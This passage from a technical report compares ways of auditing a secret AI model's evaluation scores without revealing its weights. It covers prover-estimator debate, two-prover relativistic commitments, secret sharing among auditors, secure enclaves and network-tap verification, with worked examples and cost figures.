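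An honest debater may know that a claim is false without being able to locate the error. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime. A dishonest debater might claim that it is, split the possible factors into many ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number. Certifiable sum has the same weakness if the honest prover doesn't know the true totals.

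*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around this for a broader class of problems that debaters can split into parts. One debater divides the problem, and the second estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The guarantee requires the final answer to be stable, meaning that small errors in these estimates don't change it.

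Evidence from language models is more limited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites experiments in which debate helped some weaker models judge other models' work more accurately. It also describes training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but developers still have to train models that find it. Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore studied how efficiently a learning algorithm can find the best strategies in such games when the number of strategies is exponentially large.

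## Separated provers, several auditors and trusted hardware

Competing provers help only if at least one of them is honest. Two provers who both work for the developer and are both willing to lie can still help an auditor if they cannot communicate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares this to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have spent months preparing a joint alibi, but they can't predict the questions, and neither hears what the other says.

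Ben-Or and colleagues proved that every NP statement has a two-prover proof that is perfectly zero knowledge and sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. With a single prover, that combination is very unlikely to exist. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't exchange messages once the auditor starts asking questions. The guarantee depends on the provers staying separated, not on the hardness of a mathematical problem.

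### A commitment split between two provers

The main tool is a commitment that one prover makes and the other opens. The 1988 version used arithmetic modulo 3, and the auditor had to repeat it many times to make cheating unlikely. Crépeau and Stuart (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge MIPs using Homomorphic Commitment Schemes*, describe a later version that works in a large finite field F and needs no repetition:

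1. Before the audit, the provers agree on the bit b and a random number w from F.
2. The auditor sends a random number r to the first prover, which returns y = b·r + w.
3. To open the commitment, the second prover, which has not seen r, reveals b and w. The auditor checks that y = b·r + w.

In a field of size 101, if b = 1, w = 37 and r = 58, then y = 95. The auditor knows r and y, and can work out that w is 95 if b is 0 and 37 if b is 1. The provers chose w at random, so both values are equally likely, and y reveals nothing about b even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

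Now suppose the second prover wants to be able to open the commitment either way. It needs a number w₀ that works for 0 and a number w₁ that works for 1. Then y = w₀ and y = r + w₁, so

r = w₀ − w₁.

A prover with both numbers could therefore calculate r. But the auditor chose r at random and sent it only to the first prover, so the second can do no better than guess, however much computing power it has. Its guess is correct with probability 1/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. For a field of size 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in 10¹⁸.

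This is a slightly weaker kind of binding than usual. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the second prover succeeds when it tries to open the commitment as 0 and as 1. The argument shows that p₀ + p₁ is at most 1 + 1/|F|, and *Practical relativistic bit commitment* (2014) defines binding by a limit of this form. The limit still allows both probabilities to be 1/2. For example, the first prover could compute y as a commitment to 0 when r is even and to 1 when r is odd. The second prover would then succeed half the time with either bit.

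Provers can do slightly better with entangled particles, which two parties prepare together and can later measure to get correlated results without communicating. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound under which p₀ + p₁ is then at most 1 + √(2/|F|). For the same field, the excess over 1 is still at most about one billionth.

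The auditor can also add commitments together without opening them. If it uses the same r for two commitments, then

y₁ + y₂ = (b₁ + b₂)·r + (w₁ + w₂).

With 3,506 committed scores, the second prover could reveal only the total number of harmful answers and the sum of the random numbers. The auditor would learn the total but nothing about individual answers, though it would still need a proof that each committed score is right.

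As Crépeau and Stuart note, this works for any weighted sum of committed numbers. For sumcheck, an auditor needs the value of the weights' polynomial at a random point, which is such a sum. Two separated provers could therefore supply this value without any hardness assumption. Each value reveals a little about the weights, so they could do this only a limited number of times. For a billion weights, the commitment would be about 8 gigabytes, four times the size of the model.

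### Whether one company can separate two provers

A developer controls both of its provers and could let them communicate through a hidden cable or radio, so its promise to keep them apart gives the auditor little assurance. The auditor can instead put the provers in guarded, shielded rooms or rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

*Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) explains how to do this by splitting the verifier as well, with one station close to each prover. If the stations are a distance D apart, a message from the first station takes at least D/c to reach the second, where c is the speed of light. A reply that reaches the second station before then can't depend on that message. For stations 300 metres apart, the limit is one microsecond.

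Weng and colleagues used this distance to prove that a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, one station sent random numbers to the first prover, which committed to the colour of every point. At the same moment, the other station sent a randomly chosen line to the second prover, which revealed the colours at its two ends. The replies took at most 880 nanoseconds, or 940 allowing for clock errors. The graph had 1,097 lines, and about 220,000 rounds reduced the chance of passing a false claim to e⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁴³. With fully binding commitments, half as many rounds would have been enough.

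Other groups have tried different distances and equipment. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment, run at 60 metres and at 390 metres. *Relativistic zero-knowledge protocol for NP over the internet* (Chailloux and Barsamian, 2021) describes a test on ordinary computers and network connections. The measured replies were fast enough for stations 400 or 9,000 kilometres apart, but the test covered only the key steps. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Ma, Kon and colleagues, 2025) reports a version for bank cards, run in a JPMorganChase office in Singapore.

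| | Distance | Rounds | Time | Sound against entangled provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alikhani and colleagues | 60 m | about 500,000 | about 1 s | Not proved |
| Chailloux and Barsamian | 400 km (assumed) | 340 | about 0.7 s | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | about 220,000 | 0.22 s | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | 40 m | 600,000 | 1.4 s | Not for the version timed here, but for a modified two-prover version and a three-prover one |

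Weng and colleagues warn that in a large fibre network, a prover could mislead the auditor about the prover's location. Chailloux and Barsamian's timing rule uses only the distance between the auditor's stations, so it works wherever the provers are, although the auditor must trust its own clocks.

The puzzles in all these experiments were fairly small. A model with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications for each token. A colouring puzzle that encoded those multiplications directly would have at least as many lines, and Weng and colleagues' protocol would then need more than a trillion rounds, each with a commitment to every point. Weng and colleagues also note that their proof lacks knowledge soundness, which an audit of a secret model needs.

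Commitments that rely on distance also expire quickly, because the second prover can open the commitment to any value once it learns r. Any two places on Earth are at most about 12,700 kilometres apart in a straight line, so light can travel between them within about 42 milliseconds. Sending 8 gigabytes of commitments in that time would require a connection of about 1.5 terabits per second. Provers can extend a commitment by adding rounds, and Chailloux and Barsamian mention a 2016 experiment that sustained one for 24 hours, but the security proofs they cite for such extensions do not cover entangled provers.

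A single company can therefore credibly separate two provers for a fraction of a second. That may be long enough for one round of a proof, because the provers can run the model together beforehand and then only need to send short replies on time. Any longer separation, such as sealing a model for the years in which customers rely on a certificate, requires the auditor to control the rooms where the provers are.

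### Splitting the model among several auditors

The developer could instead divide its weights among several auditors using secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. The auditors could then run the model together, but no single auditor would learn anything about the weights.

Shamir's method hides a number on a random line. Suppose one of the weights is 5, and arithmetic again wraps around at 101. The developer picks a random slope, say 2, and gives three auditors the values of 5 + 2x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two auditors can combine their values to work out the line and its value at zero, which is 5. An auditor that has only the 7 learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight s fits a line with slope 7 − s, and all slopes are equally likely.

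The auditors can calculate with these shares. To add two hidden numbers, each auditor adds its own two shares. Multiplying takes more work. Suppose an input to the model is 3, hidden on the line 3 + 4x, so that the auditors' shares are 7, 11 and 15. If each auditor multiplies its two shares, the results are 49, 99 and 165 before wrapping around. They lie on the curve

(5 + 2x)(3 + 4x) = 15 + 26x + 8x²,

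whose value at zero is 15, the correct product. It takes three points to determine such a curve, and here 3·49 − 3·99 + 165 = 15. The auditors then share their results again in a way that puts the product back on a line, without anyone learning it, and continue with the next step.

To keep the weights secret from any t auditors who pool their shares, the developer uses a polynomial of degree t instead of the line in this example. A product then has degree 2t, so at least 2t + 1 auditors must each contribute a point to recover it. The auditors therefore need an honest majority.

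That limit applies if dishonest auditors follow the protocol and only try to learn more than they should. But they may also send false shares. If three auditors hold points on a line and one reports a false value, any two of the three reported points define a line, so nobody can tell which point is false. Four auditors can identify the false share. Suppose their shares are 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the third auditor reports 20 instead of 11. The other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the four reported points. In general, correcting t false shares this way takes 3t + 1 auditors, so fewer than a third can be dishonest.

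In 1988, two teams (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) independently proved that a group within these limits can carry out any computation without a hardness assumption. In 1989, Tal Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit on lying auditors from a third of the group to half. Their method has a tiny chance of error and needs a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to receive the same message. Ten auditors can therefore tolerate three liars, or four if they have a broadcast channel.

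For the 3% claim, sharing the weights also fixes the model. Once honest auditors hold the shares and have checked them for consistency, the developer can't change a weight, so the auditors can safely draw the prompts. They can run the model on shared prompts, so that the developer never sees the test, and reveal only whether the score meets the cutoff. Neither the secrecy of the weights nor the correctness of the score depends on a limit on anyone's computing power. This is possible because the two-party impossibility result doesn't cover larger groups with enough honest members. If people score the answers, though, the auditors have to show them the answers.

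The auditors also need private connections to one another. Ordinary internet encryption is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. For an unconditional guarantee, the auditors would need physically protected lines or shared random keys as long as all their messages combined.

The method is slow for large models. Matrix products need fairly little communication, because each auditor can add up many products of shares before sending anything. But nonlinear steps, such as finding the larger of two numbers, take many multiplications in sequence, so the auditors have to exchange messages repeatedly. In 2023, a three-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its guarantee held only if every party followed the protocol. At that speed, 3,506 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly seven years.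 Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to finish such an audit within a day.

A developer might object even if the method were fast, because if too many auditors work together, they can reconstruct the weights without leaving a trace. The developer would have to be confident that this hasn't happened and won't happen later, since old shares remain usable for as long as anyone keeps them.

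### Evaluations in secure enclaves

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what happens inside. The developer and the auditor can both send their secrets there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

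1. The enclave starts from public software and generates an encryption key. The chip signs a hash of the software together with this key. The signed message is called an attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The software runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that links it to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.
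4. When customers use the model later, further attestations show that the audited model produced their answers.

The attestation is only as strong as its signature, which is computationally secure, as are the hashes and the encryption. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could certify a score without running a model at all. An enclave removes the need for compute-intensive proofs about the model's execution, but it does not make any part of the guarantee unconditional.

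Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave could not use a graphics processor, so they compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processors. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processor.

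Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which slow computation far less. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid found losses of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 when running well-configured models, and 10% to 13% when training them.

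Most of this loss comes from encrypting traffic to and between the graphics processors, and hardly any from the calculations. Each command to the processor took about 12 microseconds longer with protection switched on. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long, but sending them as a single bundle added only 4%. Badly configured software can lose 30% to 40% of its speed for this reason. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds against attackers.

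By these figures, running the 3% audit in an enclave would cost only slightly more than running the model normally, and far less than producing Solberg's cryptographic proofs. But an enclave doesn't reduce sampling error. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time in the enclave, and 2.0% and 1.7% of the time in two runs outside it. They attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. With 500 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the measured rate is within about 6 percentage points of the true rate.

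Recent pilots have focused on protecting both sides' secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect auditors' secrets especially poorly. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which staff from UK AISI and Anthropic ran an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, on a biology data set inside H100 enclaves.

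In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. It worked with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, AVERI, MLCommons and OpenMined to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the prompts came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons and the Singapore institute. The prompts stayed inside an enclave, so the auditors can use them again. Reuse is usually unsafe once a developer has seen the prompts.

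The two sides have to trust more than the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the firmware that isolates the enclave, the service that checks attestations, and the manufacturer, which has to protect the signing keys. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks for speed, which is a particular concern when the developer owns the building where the chips run.

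Using chips from several manufacturers makes an audit's score harder to falsify but makes a leak more likely. Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the parties run the same audit on several kinds of enclave, a false score goes unnoticed only if it appears on all of them, but a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the test. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker can falsify both results is 0.25%, but the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 9.75%. An auditor may therefore want a second manufacturer when the developer would prefer to use only one.

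### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chips, or any one manufacturer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system for them that does not require a chip that both sides trust. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable.

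The taps record data entering and leaving the developer's servers and send the auditor only signed hashes of it. The developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some records at random, and the developer loads them into a guarded room with no connection to the outside. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, run the model again and compare the results. Only an agreed summary, such as whether the results matched, leaves the room.

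The auditor can rely on chips it made. The developer receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can recompute the hashes on its own hardware and confirm that they contain no hidden message. Both sides can inspect the simpler analogue parts. Cankaya's design depends heavily on physical security, because someone could otherwise bypass a tap with another cable or carry data out of the room. It includes guards, sensors and random inspections.

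In the 3% example, the developer would answer all 14,023 prompts on monitored servers and report its scores. The auditor would then rerun and re-score 119 of the answers in the room. The reruns would take less than 1% of the computing needed for the full list, far less than proving those answers cryptographically. But the hashes are binding only against a developer with limited computing power, and the hardware has to produce repeatable results.

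Cankaya argues that the system doesn't have to catch every violation, because a government or company hiding its cheating has to avoid detection every time. If a check has a 5% chance of exposing a violation and exposure would cost the developer $1 billion, cheating is worthwhile only if the developer gains more than $50 million from it. This deterrent weakens if a cheater can blame a mismatch on faulty equipment, so the parties need an agreed procedure for finding the cause. Cankaya leaves that procedure as an open question.

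The cost of the whole system is also uncertain. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a design that has not yet been built, whereas enclaves are already used to run audits.

### The assumptions compared

The table describes each arrangement when the auditor uses it to check a secret model. Sampling error remains in every case.

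| Assumption | Who must be trusted | What becomes unconditional | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two provers cannot communicate during the proof | The auditor's clocks and stations, or the people guarding the rooms | Soundness and secrecy | The provers can pass a false claim, but the proof still reveals nothing about the weights |
| Fewer than a third of the auditors are dishonest, and their connections are private | More than two thirds of the auditors | Correctness of the score and secrecy of the weights | Colluding auditors can falsify the score or reconstruct the weights |
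| Fewer than half of the auditors are dishonest, and they also have a broadcast channel | More than half of the auditors | The same, with a tiny chance of error | The same |
| A secure enclave works as its manufacturer claims | The manufacturer, the firmware and the attestation service | Nothing, because attestation relies on computational signatures | An attacker may forge a score or read the weights and the test |
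| Taps record all traffic, and the room for reruns is secure | Guards and inspectors, and each side's own chips | Nothing, because the records rely on computational hashes | The developer can hide some of its computation, or its secrets can leak from the room |
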